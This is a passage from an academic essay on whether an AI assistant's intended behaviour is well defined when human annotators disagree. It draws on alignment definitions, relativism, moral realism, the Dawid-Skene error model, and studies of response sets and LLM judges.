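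But the definition concerns what a system is trying to do, which can differ from what its operator intends. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges. He calls this behaviour aligned because the assistant was trying to do what H wanted. By the same reasoning, an assistant that refuses to write Amira's poem because it wrongly concludes that she would want it to refuse is aligned with her, but hasn't given the response she intends. Christiano also doesn't claim that every H has a definite answer. He writes that "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. His definition therefore doesn't guarantee that each annotator has an answer, as the relative view requires.

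The principal can also change without anyone noticing. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described his idea of "intent alignment" as AI trying to do what "you" want. His example of misalignment was a system that wants paperclips when "humanity wants human flourishing". He had moved from an operator to "you" and then to humanity. The change doesn't matter in his example, since hardly anyone wants a world of paperclips, but with the poem, the operator and the rest of humanity may want different things.

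In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, who may not act as the principal would like. LaCroix argues that every instance of misalignment is "indexed to" a particular principal or set of principals, so one model can be well aligned relative to its developer and misaligned relative to a regulator. The possible principals include people who build, sell or use a system and people whom it merely affects, such as a believer who comes across Amira's poem online. Indexing misalignment to principals doesn't determine how to rank them, so it leaves open whether the believer's wishes should count for as much as Amira's.

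The paper also explains why naming "humanity" as the principal doesn't help. If "human values" are the specific preferences that everybody shares, the set of them shrinks as people are added, until it is effectively empty. In the poem example, three people are enough to empty it, because no response is acceptable to all of Amira, Ben and Chloe. The values that everybody does share, such as justice, are too abstract to determine what the assistant should write.

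LaCroix concludes that complete alignment for all relevant principals is "incoherent" for sufficiently complex systems. This is too strong, because the demand for a response that all ten annotators accept makes sense even when no response meets it. None does for the poem, but many probably do for a request for a pancake recipe. A developer can check whether a response meets the demand, which wouldn't be possible if the demand were meaningless. LaCroix allows that narrow systems come closer to being aligned without qualification, and gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Its target is easy to state and relatively few people have a direct stake in it. The relative view can account for such cases, because when everyone intends the same behaviour, there is no need to specify whose intention is meant.

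### Do annotators still contradict each other?

Amira and Ben have heard each other's reasons and think they disagree. If contextualism is right, they don't, because she has said that the request is acceptable by her standards and he has said that it isn't acceptable by his, and each could agree with the other's statement. Sodoma discusses this as the "problem of lost disagreement".

Relativism restores the contradiction between the annotators' judgments, but then it is hard to see why they would argue. If each should say whatever is true by their own standards, and each knows the other is doing so, neither has a reason to correct the other.

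A better reply is that people can disagree without contradicting each other. On Sodoma's definition, two people disagree if they hold attitudes that one person couldn't coherently combine, and the attitudes needn't be beliefs. Amira wants the assistant to write the poem and Ben wants it to decline. Nobody could coherently aim for both, so they disagree even if everything they say is compatible.

This reply holds only if Amira and Ben are judging the same assistant. If Amira wants her own assistant to write the poem and Ben wants his to decline, both can have what they want. An annotator who reads "Should the assistant comply?" on a form can't tell whether the question is about their own assistant or a shared one, so the same disagreement in labels could come from people who are in conflict or from people who aren't.

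Sodoma prefers to explain moral disputes between communities as "metalinguistic negotiation", an idea from David Plunkett and Tim Sundell. Two people cooking chili together may argue about whether it is spicy, though both know how it tastes. They are negotiating what should count as spicy in the dish they will share. Amira and Ben could likewise be negotiating which standard "inappropriate" should refer to in the company's guidelines. This explains why they bother to argue, and it fits the work of a policy team well.

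The relative view also leaves a disagreement unresolved. Amira and Ben are now arguing about which standard should govern the assistant, and listing what each person's standard requires doesn't settle that. A defender can make the answer to this question relative to each person too, but Amira's answer may conflict with Ben's. The relative view can describe each side precisely, but it gives a developer no reason to favour either.

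### Can people be wrong about their own answers?

If the intended response is whatever a person accepts, it can seem that nobody ever gives a wrong label and that disagreement is no reason to think again. In Sodoma's examples, two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45 should both check their arithmetic, whereas people who disagree about liquorice have nothing to check. Disagreement about the poem would then be like disagreement about liquorice.

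But people can misapply their own standards. Kölbel describes Bob, who thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. A photograph could change his mind without changing his taste. Similarly, Ben might accept jokes about a religion's teachings but not about its founder's family. If he misreads the request as being about the family, he will tick "decline" even though his own standard permits the poem. His label then lies outside A(Ben, poem), the set of responses he would accept on careful consideration.

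Other people's answers can therefore be worth hearing on the relative view. If Ben points out that the poem would probably be used to taunt a particular congregation, and Amira cares about that too, he has given her a reason, by her own standard, to change her answer. His disagreement matters less to her when their standards have less in common.

The reply works only if a person's standard is more than the label they give. If a researcher infers Ben's standard only from his answer to this one request, that answer can't be wrong. The researcher needs other evidence, such as the principles Ben states or his answers to similar requests. The reply also requires Ben to have a settled standard that he could misapply, and he may not have one.

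In practice it is hard to separate mistakes from differences in standards. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, point out that when researchers invite personal judgements, they have no reference label to show which disagreements come from error. Fleisig and colleagues mention one partial solution, which is to include items so clear-cut that no reasonable person could differ about them. That catches inattentive annotators, but it wouldn't catch Ben, who is careful and misread one request.

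A person's standard could also be bad. Suppose an annotator wants the poem written because he despises the religion and hopes to humiliate its followers. Someone who holds the relative view can say that he is wrong by Amira's standards, or by the company's, but not that he is wrong regardless of anyone's standards. Sodoma argues that moral relativists needn't regard all moral systems as equally good, since calling them equally good seems to presuppose the absolute standard that relativists reject. The relative view still won't satisfy a critic who thinks the annotator's contempt is wrong whatever anyone's standards are.

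### When the task supplies a rule

Many annotators are never asked to judge by their own standards. A moderator at a social media company has to decide whether a post breaks the company's rules. If the rules are clear, two moderators who give opposite answers about the same post can't both be right, and one of them can't defend her answer by saying that the post is fine by her own standards.

Röttger and colleagues call a task *descriptive* if it invites annotators' personal beliefs and *prescriptive* if it asks them to apply a single belief stated in guidelines. Disagreement may be what the researchers want to measure in a descriptive task, but in a prescriptive task it means that somebody has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate.

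To show the difference, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition of hate speech.

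| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The descriptive group's figures imply that annotators who labelled at random, but chose each label as often as this group did, would still have agreed about 67% of the time, so 73.9% is a poor result.

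The high agreement in the prescriptive group is evidence against the view that labels always report personal standards. Annotators were assigned to groups at random, so those who received the guidelines presumably had personal views as varied as everyone else's, but those views had little effect on their answers. The control group's results fit the relative view better. Its members were asked about shared criteria, but they agreed no more than people who had reported their feelings, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues take this to suggest that annotators with little guidance tend to apply their own views. A developer who asks about a rule can therefore collect personal standards without realising it.

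Defenders of the relative view can answer that a prescriptive task is still relative to whoever wrote the guidelines. That is correct, but it requires them to give up part of the original claim. Once the guidelines supply the standard, annotators are all trying to measure the same thing, and some of them fail. They report separate standards only when the task is descriptive, or so vague that they treat it as descriptive. High agreement also doesn't show that the guidelines are good. Someone had to choose which belief to write down, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can disregard minority views.

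Kellert and colleagues' study is another example of a task with a shared standard. Four students scored 6,323 answers to questions about COVID-19, collected in Ecuador and Peru, by how closely the answers matched official health guidance. The identity of the annotator accounted for only 1.1% of the variance in the scores, while the question accounted for 33.7%. They conclude that the disagreement came mainly from the task and not from individual annotators. Their figures support only the narrower conclusion that none of the four was consistently much more generous than the others. Scores would also vary between questions if respondents found some questions harder, even if the annotators agreed about every answer. The four had also trained on the same rubric and attended the same university, so their standards may have been unusually similar.

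No guidelines cover every case, so annotators sometimes have to use their own judgement. One dataset may therefore contain the company's standard on some items and the annotators' own on others, and nobody can tell which is which from the labels alone. *Let Guidelines Guide You (2024)* proposes that annotators record the guidelines they applied to each item along with its label. If Ben declines the poem and cites a rule against inciting religious hatred, a reviewer can check whether he applied the rule correctly. If he can't cite any rule, he probably used his own judgement.

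## The view that one right answer exists and disagreement hides it

If Ben misreads the request for the poem and ticks "decline", his mistake explains why he and Amira differ, without any theory of intended behaviour. Some people think nearly all disagreement between annotators is like this. On their view, the request has one right response, and Amira, Ben and Chloe differ because at least two of them have made a careless mistake, lacked some information or judged badly. If so, I(*x*) has a value after all, and the task is to find it.

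This view is often correct. Two doctors may ask a patient about his symptoms and write down different answers, but the patient still has only one medical history.

### Estimating a hidden answer

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used patient records of this kind to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes, even when nobody knows the patient's "true" response. The problem looks circular, because measuring mistakes requires the true responses, and finding those requires knowing who makes mistakes. Dawid and Skene guess the responses, use the guess to estimate the error rates, use those rates to improve the guess, and repeat.

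Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, set out the model in detail. It has three unknowns:

- the true label of each item
- the prevalence of each label, which is the share of items for which it is the true one
- an error table for each annotator, which gives the probability that she chooses each label when the true label is "comply", when it is "decline", and so on

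The estimation then goes as follows:

1. Guess the true labels, for example from the share of votes each label received.
2. Treat the guess as correct. Count how common each label is, and how often each annotator chose each label on items of each true type. This gives the prevalences and the error tables.
3. Use them to recalculate how probable each label is for each item. For a given label, multiply its prevalence by the probability that each annotator would have answered as she did if that label were true.
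4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In Passonneau and Carpenter's worked example, three annotators, here called Dana, Eli and Fay, choose between labels 1 and 2. Dana and Eli choose 1, and Fay chooses 2.

| If the true label is | Prevalence | Chance Dana says 1 | Chance Eli says 1 | Chance Fay says 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.00975 |
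| 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.0768 |

Dividing each product by their sum gives label 1 a probability of 0.11 and label 2 a probability of 0.89. Fay's label comes out ahead of the majority's because Dana and Eli often say 1 when the truth is 2, Fay seldom says 2 when the truth is 1, and label 2 is four times as common to begin with. An annotator who answers at random has no effect on the result, because her label is equally likely whatever the truth is.

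Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to 45 words whose meaning varies with the sentence, using up to 25 crowdsourced labels for each occurrence. The model assigned a high probability to one meaning for most occurrences, even for words with low agreement among trained annotators. Low agreement therefore doesn't show that an item has no right answer.

The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", can settle on a solution that is better than any nearby one but isn't the best overall, because the function it maximises is non-convex. Yuchen Zhang, Xi Chen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Spectral Methods Meet EM* that this non-convexity makes the procedure's performance hard to justify theoretically.

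The model's assumption that each item has exactly one true label is a more serious problem for the present question. An item's label probabilities must add up to 1, so they can represent uncertainty about which label is true, but not the possibility that two are true or that none is.

Suppose ten annotators judge 200 requests. They all say "comply" to 50 and "decline" to another 50. On the remaining 100, the same six always say "comply" and the same four always say "decline". The model assumes that each request has one true label. Its best fit makes that label "comply" for all 100, because that implies 400 mistakes, while "decline" would imply 600. Each of the four then has an error rate of two-thirds on requests whose true label is "comply". But the labels would be the same if nobody had made a mistake and the two groups had different standards.

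### Ambiguous text, incomplete guidelines and annotators' habits

A better case for the one-answer view would explain where particular disagreements come from. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, tried to do this for judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. They examined 450 sentence pairs with 100 labels each, and 60 more on which the original five annotators reached no majority. They found ten causes of disagreement and grouped them into three classes.

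| Class of cause | Example | Why annotators differ |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain meaning | A place squeezed in "about forty thousand people". Does it follow that it doesn't hold many? | They differ over how many people count as "many" |
| Incomplete guidelines | Nur Jahan's father was Mughal Prime Minister. Does that contradict the claim that her husband was? | The guidelines don't say whether to assume that both sentences refer to the same holder of the office |
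| Annotator behaviour | 58% of a company's hospital beds lie empty. Does it follow that they are empty, "said the report"? | Some overlook the added report, which the first sentence doesn't mention |

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that different causes of disagreement need different treatment. Clearer instructions can usually fix gaps in the guidelines. Some annotator habits are probably errors, such as deciding that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. Ambiguity in the text itself remains however good the instructions are.

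Someone who believes in one right answer can accept all of this. If the text is ambiguous, each reading may have one right answer, and the annotators may just lack the information to tell which reading is meant. For the poem, that information might include who is asking and where the poem will appear.

But a clarification can produce agreement without helping annotators discover a right answer. Most would presumably label the pair a contradiction if the guidelines told them to assume that both sentences about the Prime Minister refer to the same person, and "can't tell" if the guidelines told them not to. Either rule would produce agreement, so the agreement wouldn't show that a right answer existed before somebody wrote the rule.

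### Disagreement about AI responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets where people compared pairs of AI responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then studied samples of these pairs by hand. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

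| What the disagreement was about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

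Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, since people differ over whether a question about gold and silver necklaces deserves 53 words or 356. But the percentages are weaker evidence for it than they look. The "errors" row counts mistakes in the AI's responses, which annotators may have missed or taken more or less seriously. None of the ten categories covers inattentive annotators. If an annotator picked the longer reply by accident, a researcher looking for a sensible cause would probably attribute the disagreement to length. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 on the two datasets.

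Missing information could also explain the disagreement in some of the other rows under the one-answer view. One user told an assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One response described the program, and the other started to play the part. The annotators might well have agreed if they had known which the user wanted. They might also have agreed about length if they had known whether the user was in a hurry. But in both cases the missing information is what a particular person wants. Supplying it amounts to naming a principal, which the annotator-relative view requires.

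Treating disagreement as noise causes a problem for developers even if disagreement does hide one right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. An assistant trained on these models' scores learns to take one side with full confidence.

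### Asking the annotators to look again

Asking the people who disagreed is a more direct way to find out how much disagreement is error. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three annotators answer a series of questions about what each of several hundred Reddit comments implied. For 47 of the English comments, the annotators, who were experts, reviewed their answers alongside one another's, corrected their errors and classified the remaining differences.

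The three had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted one another's compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question, so a good deal of the original disagreement was only apparent.

This result supports the one-answer view less than it first appears to, because corrected errors accounted for only 2% to 21% of comments, depending on the question. On most questions, compatible answers accounted for more. For example, one comment blamed President Erdogan for turning Turkey into an Islamic state and discussed whether an earthquake was God's punishment. One annotator recorded that harm had come to Muslim Turks, and another that Erdogan had behaved badly. The annotators accepted both answers as correct. Scoring a model against a dataset that kept only one of these answers would wrongly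 penalise it for giving the other.

The annotators also agreed much less about whole interpretations than about single questions. Their complete interpretations of what a comment implied matched in only 4% of cases, or 43% after they allowed for errors and compatible answers. Most of the remaining cases involved differences they called subjective, where each annotator stood by her own reading but recognised that the others came from a valid understanding of the comment.

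The sample is small, and Schouten and colleagues chose comments where the annotators had already agreed on some basic questions. Seeing a colleague's answer may also have persuaded some annotators to call their own a mistake. The task was to say what a comment implied, so the percentages can't be applied to disputes about what an assistant should do.

### Sharp boundaries that nobody can see

The philosophical versions of the one-answer view don't depend on anyone being careless. One is epistemicism, the theory that every vague word has a sharp boundary we don't know. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) explains it with a heap of sand from which someone removes one grain at a time. Epistemicists think there is an exact number of grains at which it stops being a heap. In the best-known version, which Timothy Williamson defends, nobody could find out the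 number, because it depends on details of how people use the word "heap" that are too fine for anyone to track.

An epistemicist would say there is an exact degree of scorn at which a satirical poem becomes too scornful to write. If the request falls just to one side of that point, either Amira or Ben is wrong, though neither could know which. This view keeps the simple rule that every claim is either true or false, which supervaluationists give up. But Dobbe and colleagues call the pure form of the theory counterintuitive, and it is hard to see how people's use of "too scornful" could fix such a precise line.

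Even if epistemicism is true, it doesn't refute the relative view. "Too scornful by Amira's standards" is also vague, so it would have its own sharp boundary, which could differ from Ben's. The theory also doesn't help a developer decide when an assistant should decline, because nobody can locate the boundary.

Dobbe and colleagues see a similar outlook in AI research that treats human values as a fixed but unknown quantity. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines that try to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Like Dawid and Skene's model, this approach can express uncertainty about the right answer more easily than doubt that one exists. Dobbe and colleagues think that no prior standard or consensus exists for some questions about how a system should behave, and that the people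 affected need to deliberate about those questions.

### Moral truth and moral disagreement

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (Enoch, 2008) defends a strong form of this view against the objection that people disagree too much about morality for realism to be true.

He first points out that disagreement doesn't entail that there is no truth. Many ancient Greeks thought slavery was permissible, and we think it isn't. So no answer has always been accepted by everyone, but the Greeks who accepted slavery may have been wrong.

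The more careful objection is that moral disagreement is perhaps best explained by differences in culture and ways of life, rather than by many people's failure to see moral truths. Enoch replies that some of it isn't really moral disagreement. Two people who want to save as many lives as possible may disagree about which switch to press, and people who treat the dead differently may have different beliefs about what happens after death. But he doubts that all moral disagreement would vanish if everyone had the facts, since a Nazi wouldn't come to believe in human rights just by learning the physiology of pain.

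Enoch thinks realists have plenty of explanations for the rest. Moral questions are complicated, people reason badly, and some find it hard to imagine another person's position. He puts particular weight on self-interest. If Peter Singer and Peter Unger are right that we should give almost all our money to famine relief, nearly everyone has a strong motive not to notice. Self-interest would also explain why people disagree more about morality than about mathematics, where they usually have less to lose. He gives little weight to the idea that disputed moral questions are indeterminate, because both sides would then be wrong to think these questions have a determinate answer.

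Self-interest doesn't explain the split over the poem nearly as well, since an annotator presumably earns the same fee whichever answer she gives. Enoch adds that culture and ways of life can distort judgement. Ben's upbringing might make him oversensitive to mockery of religion, but Amira's might equally make her overlook the harm it does. On this explanation one of them could be wrong, but it doesn't show which.

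Enoch says he is arguing only that disagreement is a poor argument against realism, not that realism is true. His reply also covers only moral questions. Someone who thinks slavery is objectively wrong needn't think there is an objectively right number of words to write about necklaces. A moral fact about the poem would determine the intended response only for a principal who wants the assistant to do what is morally right.

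### What remains after the errors

People who believe in one right answer sometimes trust the majority for that reason, which is justified only if annotators are right more often than not and don't tend to make the same mistakes. In the hospital beds example, 97 of 100 annotators said that the second sentence followed from the first. Read strictly, it doesn't, because the first sentence mentions no report, so the three dissenters had the better answer. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a similar problem in a project to find names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same difficult names. They also note that two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes/no question agree perfectly.

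Dawid and Skene's model can favour a minority, as it did with Fay, but only if the rest of the data suggest that the minority is more reliable. If four annotators understand religious satire better than the other six but are outvoted on every request involving it, the model will treat their better-informed answers as errors.

Removing mistakes and supplying missing context still leaves some disagreement, which may not all be error. A developer could test whether it is by choosing annotators who do equally well on requests with uncontroversial answers, giving them the same context and complete guidelines, and letting them hear each other's reasons and correct themselves. If error is the cause, the split should shrink. If it shrinks because people move towards the minority's answer, the minority probably knew something the majority didn't. If it stays the same size, with the same people on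 each side, carelessness and ignorance are poor explanations. Where the annotators also accept each other's answers as valid, as they often did in the ToxiREX study, there is little reason left to think anyone made a mistake.

No such check is routine yet. Jayaweera and Dorr report that, even for the simpler task of comparing sentences, no established method separates disagreement caused by ambiguous text from disagreement caused by guidelines or annotators.

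The test also requires a definition of error that doesn't refer to the disputed answer. If a developer counts Ben as mistaken merely because he would decline the poem, no result could show that the disagreement was genuine. A moral realist can still say Ben is wrong after he has passed every check, just as a well-informed and careful Greek could have been wrong about slavery. But the realist would need to support that claim with a moral argument about the poem, because more labels wouldn't support it.

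## What ratings can show about which view is right

Suppose a developer asks two groups of 100 careful annotators whether an assistant should write the satirical poem or decline, and each person must tick one answer. In the divided group, 50 people accept only "write it" and 50 accept only "decline". In the flexible group, everyone accepts either response, so each person tosses a coin. Both groups' answers split about 50 to 50.

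The developer couldn't tell the two groups apart from the usual statistics. In either group, two people drawn at random agree about half the time, which is no better than chance. But whatever the assistant does, it disappoints 50 people in the divided group and nobody in the flexible group. Annotator-relative determinacy, the claim that each person accepts exactly one response, is true only of the divided group.

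### Two ways to tell the groups apart

One way to tell the divided group from the flexible group is to let annotators tick every answer they would accept. Everyone in the divided group ticks only one of the two answers, while everyone in the flexible group ticks both.

The other way is to ask the same people the same question some weeks later. Everyone in the divided group gives the same answer as before, so their self-agreement is 100%. In the flexible group, a second coin toss matches the first half the time, so the expected self-agreement is 50%.

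Repeating the question doesn't distinguish the two groups if people break ties by habit. Half the flexible group might always decline when they could go either way, and the other half might always help. They would give the same answers every time and look like the divided group, although all of them would still accept either response. Shuffling the options can reveal a habit of ticking the top box, but not a habit of caution. Response sets, in which raters mark every response they would accept, show that people with either habit are flexible.

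Intermediate results are also hard to interpret. If self-agreement is 82%, everyone might accept just one response but tick the wrong box 10% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Or 64% of people might never slip while the other 36% choose between the two responses with equal probability (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2 = 0.82). Asking a third time doesn't help, because either way 73% of people would give the same answer all three times. After four rounds, the figure would be about 66% in the first case and 69% in the second, but this difference is small, and by then people may remember their earlier answers.

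Response sets also have a weakness, because the answers depend on how the question is worded. Guerdan and colleagues have raters select every option that is "reasonable". Amira might think "decline" is a reasonable answer for somebody like Ben to give, but still reject it as what the assistant should do. She would then tick both options if asked what is reasonable, but only one if asked what she would accept. Raters who disagree about what the assistant should do, but find each other's answers reasonable, could therefore look as if they would accept either option.

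An annotator who accepts both labels may still have a settled view. She may have thought about the poem for a week and concluded that either response is fine, and she would say so again next month. Another annotator may tick both boxes because she is torn, and on some days thinks that writing the poem insults believers and on others that declining insults the user. Only the torn annotator is a case of within-person indeterminacy. A developer could distinguish the two by adding an "I can't decide" box, though neither has the single answer that annotator-relative determinacy requires.

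### What a forced choice leaves out

The problem affects forced-choice forms in general, which allow only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on replacing human raters with language models, analyses it mathematically.

Their model describes how a person's view becomes a tick on a form. She starts with her stable response set, and a lapse of attention may add or remove an option. If the form allows one answer, she then picks an option from whatever set she has. For a single item, this gives

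*O* = *F* *E* *θ*

where *θ* lists the share of people with each stable response set, *E* is a table of how likely each lapse is, *F* is a table of how likely people are to pick each option from each set, and *O* is the share of votes each option receives.

The table *F* can decide the result. Suppose there are no lapses and that, of 100 annotators, 20 accept only "write it", 30 accept only "decline" and 50 accept both. If the 50 who accept both are cautious and 80% of them tick "decline", the vote is 70 to 30 for declining. If 80% of them tick "write it" instead, the vote is 60 to 40 for writing. The gold label changes even though the same 70 people would accept the poem and the same 80 would accept a refusal.

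Guerdan and colleagues prove that a developer can work backwards from the votes to the response sets only when the task is "fully specified", which means that the form offers as many options as there are possible response sets. Otherwise, infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same votes.

The 50–50 split shows why. Let *a* be the share of people who accept only "write it", *b* the share who accept only "decline" and *c* the share who accept both and toss a fair coin. Then

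*a* + *c*/2 = 0.5 and *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

There are two equations and three unknowns, so *c* could be anything from 0 to 1. The divided group has *c* = 0 and the flexible group has *c* = 1. A mixed group with 30% in each camp and 40% who accept both fits equally well. More annotators wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise.

A third option, "either is fine", solves the problem if people are told to choose it whenever both responses are acceptable. The developer can then read *a*, *b* and *c* off the form. This becomes unwieldy with more responses. Adding the milder version of the poem makes seven response sets possible, so it is simpler to let people tick several boxes.

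Guerdan and colleagues suggest that developers who already have a large collection of forced choices collect both kinds of rating on a small part of it. The developer can then estimate how often someone who ticked "decline" would also have accepted "write it", and apply that rate to the rest. The estimate is reliable only if people break ties in the same way throughout the collection. A rate measured on requests for pancake recipes, where hardly anyone would accept a refusal, would be badly wrong for satirical poems. The researchers also assume that raters with the same response set are equally likely to pick each option, and acknowledge that this may not hold in practice.

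### Choosing an automated judge

Guerdan and colleagues then tested how much this matters when a developer chooses a language model as an automated judge. They used nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or a comment is toxic. The model that best matched people's forced choices could perform up to 31% worse as a judge than the model chosen by comparing response sets.

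They measured performance on two jobs. One was filtering, where the judge should allow and suppress the same outputs that people would. The other was estimating how many outputs have some property, such as toxicity.

The poem example shows that an automated judge can match the majority's ratings and still break the developer's rule. If the flexible people among the 100 annotators above are cautious, 70 annotators tick "decline", so a judge that accepts only "decline" matches the majority. But if the developer's rule is to allow whatever at least half of people would accept, this judge would block a poem that 70 annotators accept. Another judge that accepts both responses, and ticks "write it" when forced to choose, is marked wrong even though the largest group of annotators also accepts both.

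Language models differ in how they break such ties. In the task about fluent summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated that a model that had ticked the negative answer would also have accepted "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest on one common measure of agreement for this task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at estimating the proportion of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error. On one task about whether a sentence follows from another, however, the best judge did rank highest on a standard measure.

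However, the researchers had to simulate people's response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They varied how many people they assumed would have accepted a second label. The experiments therefore show what goes wrong if many people accept more than one label, but not how many do. The researchers also defined the two jobs in terms of response sets, which favours any method of choosing a judge that uses them. That is fair if the developer cares about what people would accept, but it means the 31% can't be used to argue that developers should care about this.

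The theorem matters more than the experiments for the dispute about intended behaviour. It implies that if each person casts one forced-choice vote on a contested request, the results can't show whether each voter had a single answer, however many people vote.

### Separating personal answers from error

A developer can learn more by knowing who gave which label on many requests. If the poem is one of 200 requests about religion, and the same 50 people decline every time, their choices are clearly not random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses patterns of this kind to estimate how much disagreement comes from the items, how much from the annotators and how much from chance.

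Survey researchers distinguish error in a person's answers from real differences between people. If a man who watches three hours of television a day reports two hours when first asked and four when asked again, the difference between his answers is error. If his neighbour watches none, the difference between them is real. In annotation, researchers usually want to measure the item rather than the person, so they treat differences between people as error, as in Dawid and Skene's model.

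Chew and colleagues allow the truth to vary with the person as well as the item:

*μ*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ

Here *μ*ᵢⱼ is the right label for item *j* according to person *i*, *μ*ⱼ is the part everyone shares, and *δ*ᵢⱼ is that person's stable deviation from it. If *δ* is always zero, each item has one right label for everyone. Three kinds of error also affect the label the person actually gives.

| Component | Meaning | Example |
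|---|---|---|
| *μ*ⱼ | Shared truth about the item | Nobody wants a poem that invents crimes |
| *δ*ᵢⱼ | A person's stable deviation on that item | Ben minds mockery of this founder more than most people do |
| *β*ⱼ | Difficulty of the item | "Satirical" could mean teasing or scornful, which confuses everybody |
| *ρ*ᵢ | A person's tendency across all items | Chloe often misses sarcasm, whatever the request |
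| *σ*ᵢⱼₜ | Noise on one occasion | Amira is tired and ticks the wrong box |

The statistical version adds the components on a log-odds scale, so the same tendency changes the probability of a label more when that probability is near one half. For example, a tendency of size 1 raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%.

In these terms, the divided group's split comes from *δ* and the flexible group's from *σ*. However, an annotator who habitually breaks ties the same way would give the same answer each time, so the habit would look like a truth relative to that person, even if the question were repeated.

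It is also hard to tell *δ* from *ρ*. If Ben declines more often than others on every request, he might have a stricter standard, or he might keep making the same mistake. Chew and colleagues try to separate the two by having annotators review their own labels later. They treat a label that Ben still upholds as his personal truth and one that he rejects as an error. But this catches only the mistakes that annotators notice on a second reading, and if Chloe missed the sarcasm in a request once, she may well miss it again.

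### Four annotators and 500 sentence pairs

Chew and colleagues tried the framework on VariErr, short for "Variation versus Error", a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later, the same annotators judged the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, in a blinded review.

The researchers analysed these data under two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, errors varied most across items, with a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across labelling occasions. When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected it, the standard deviation was 1.19 across annotators and 0.05 across items. They take this reversal as a sign that disagreement reflects stable differences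 between people.

That reading depends heavily on how often people retract their own labels. Under the fitted model, a typical annotator would reject about 7% of her own labels, one who was a standard deviation more self-critical about 21%, and one who was a standard deviation less self-critical about 2%. So some people are much more willing than others to admit a mistake, and that willingness has little to do with whether they hold different answers.

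On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher, yet the odds that an annotator rejected her own label were about a third lower. Chew and colleagues suggest that the annotators found their own readings coherent even when others disagreed, as people in the divided group would. But the flexible group would behave the same way, because somebody who thinks two labels are acceptable has no reason to reject the one she chose. The measure of ambiguity also came from the annotations, so it isn't independent evidence.

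The main test measures which annotators accept whose labels. Each annotator is both a labeller and a judge of labels, and the model divides the variation in acceptance among four sources. A typical label had about a 90% chance of being accepted. The last column converts each variance into the acceptance rates for cases one standard deviation below and above the typical one.

| Source of variation | Variance | Acceptance rate |
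|---|---|---|
| Judge (how lenient she is) | 1.16 | 76% to 97% |
| Item (how readily judges accept labels on it) | 0.94 | 78% to 96% |
| Labeller–judge pair (how well the two understand each other) | 0.23 | 86% to 94% |
| Labeller (how acceptable her labels are to everyone) | 0.02 | 89% to 92% |

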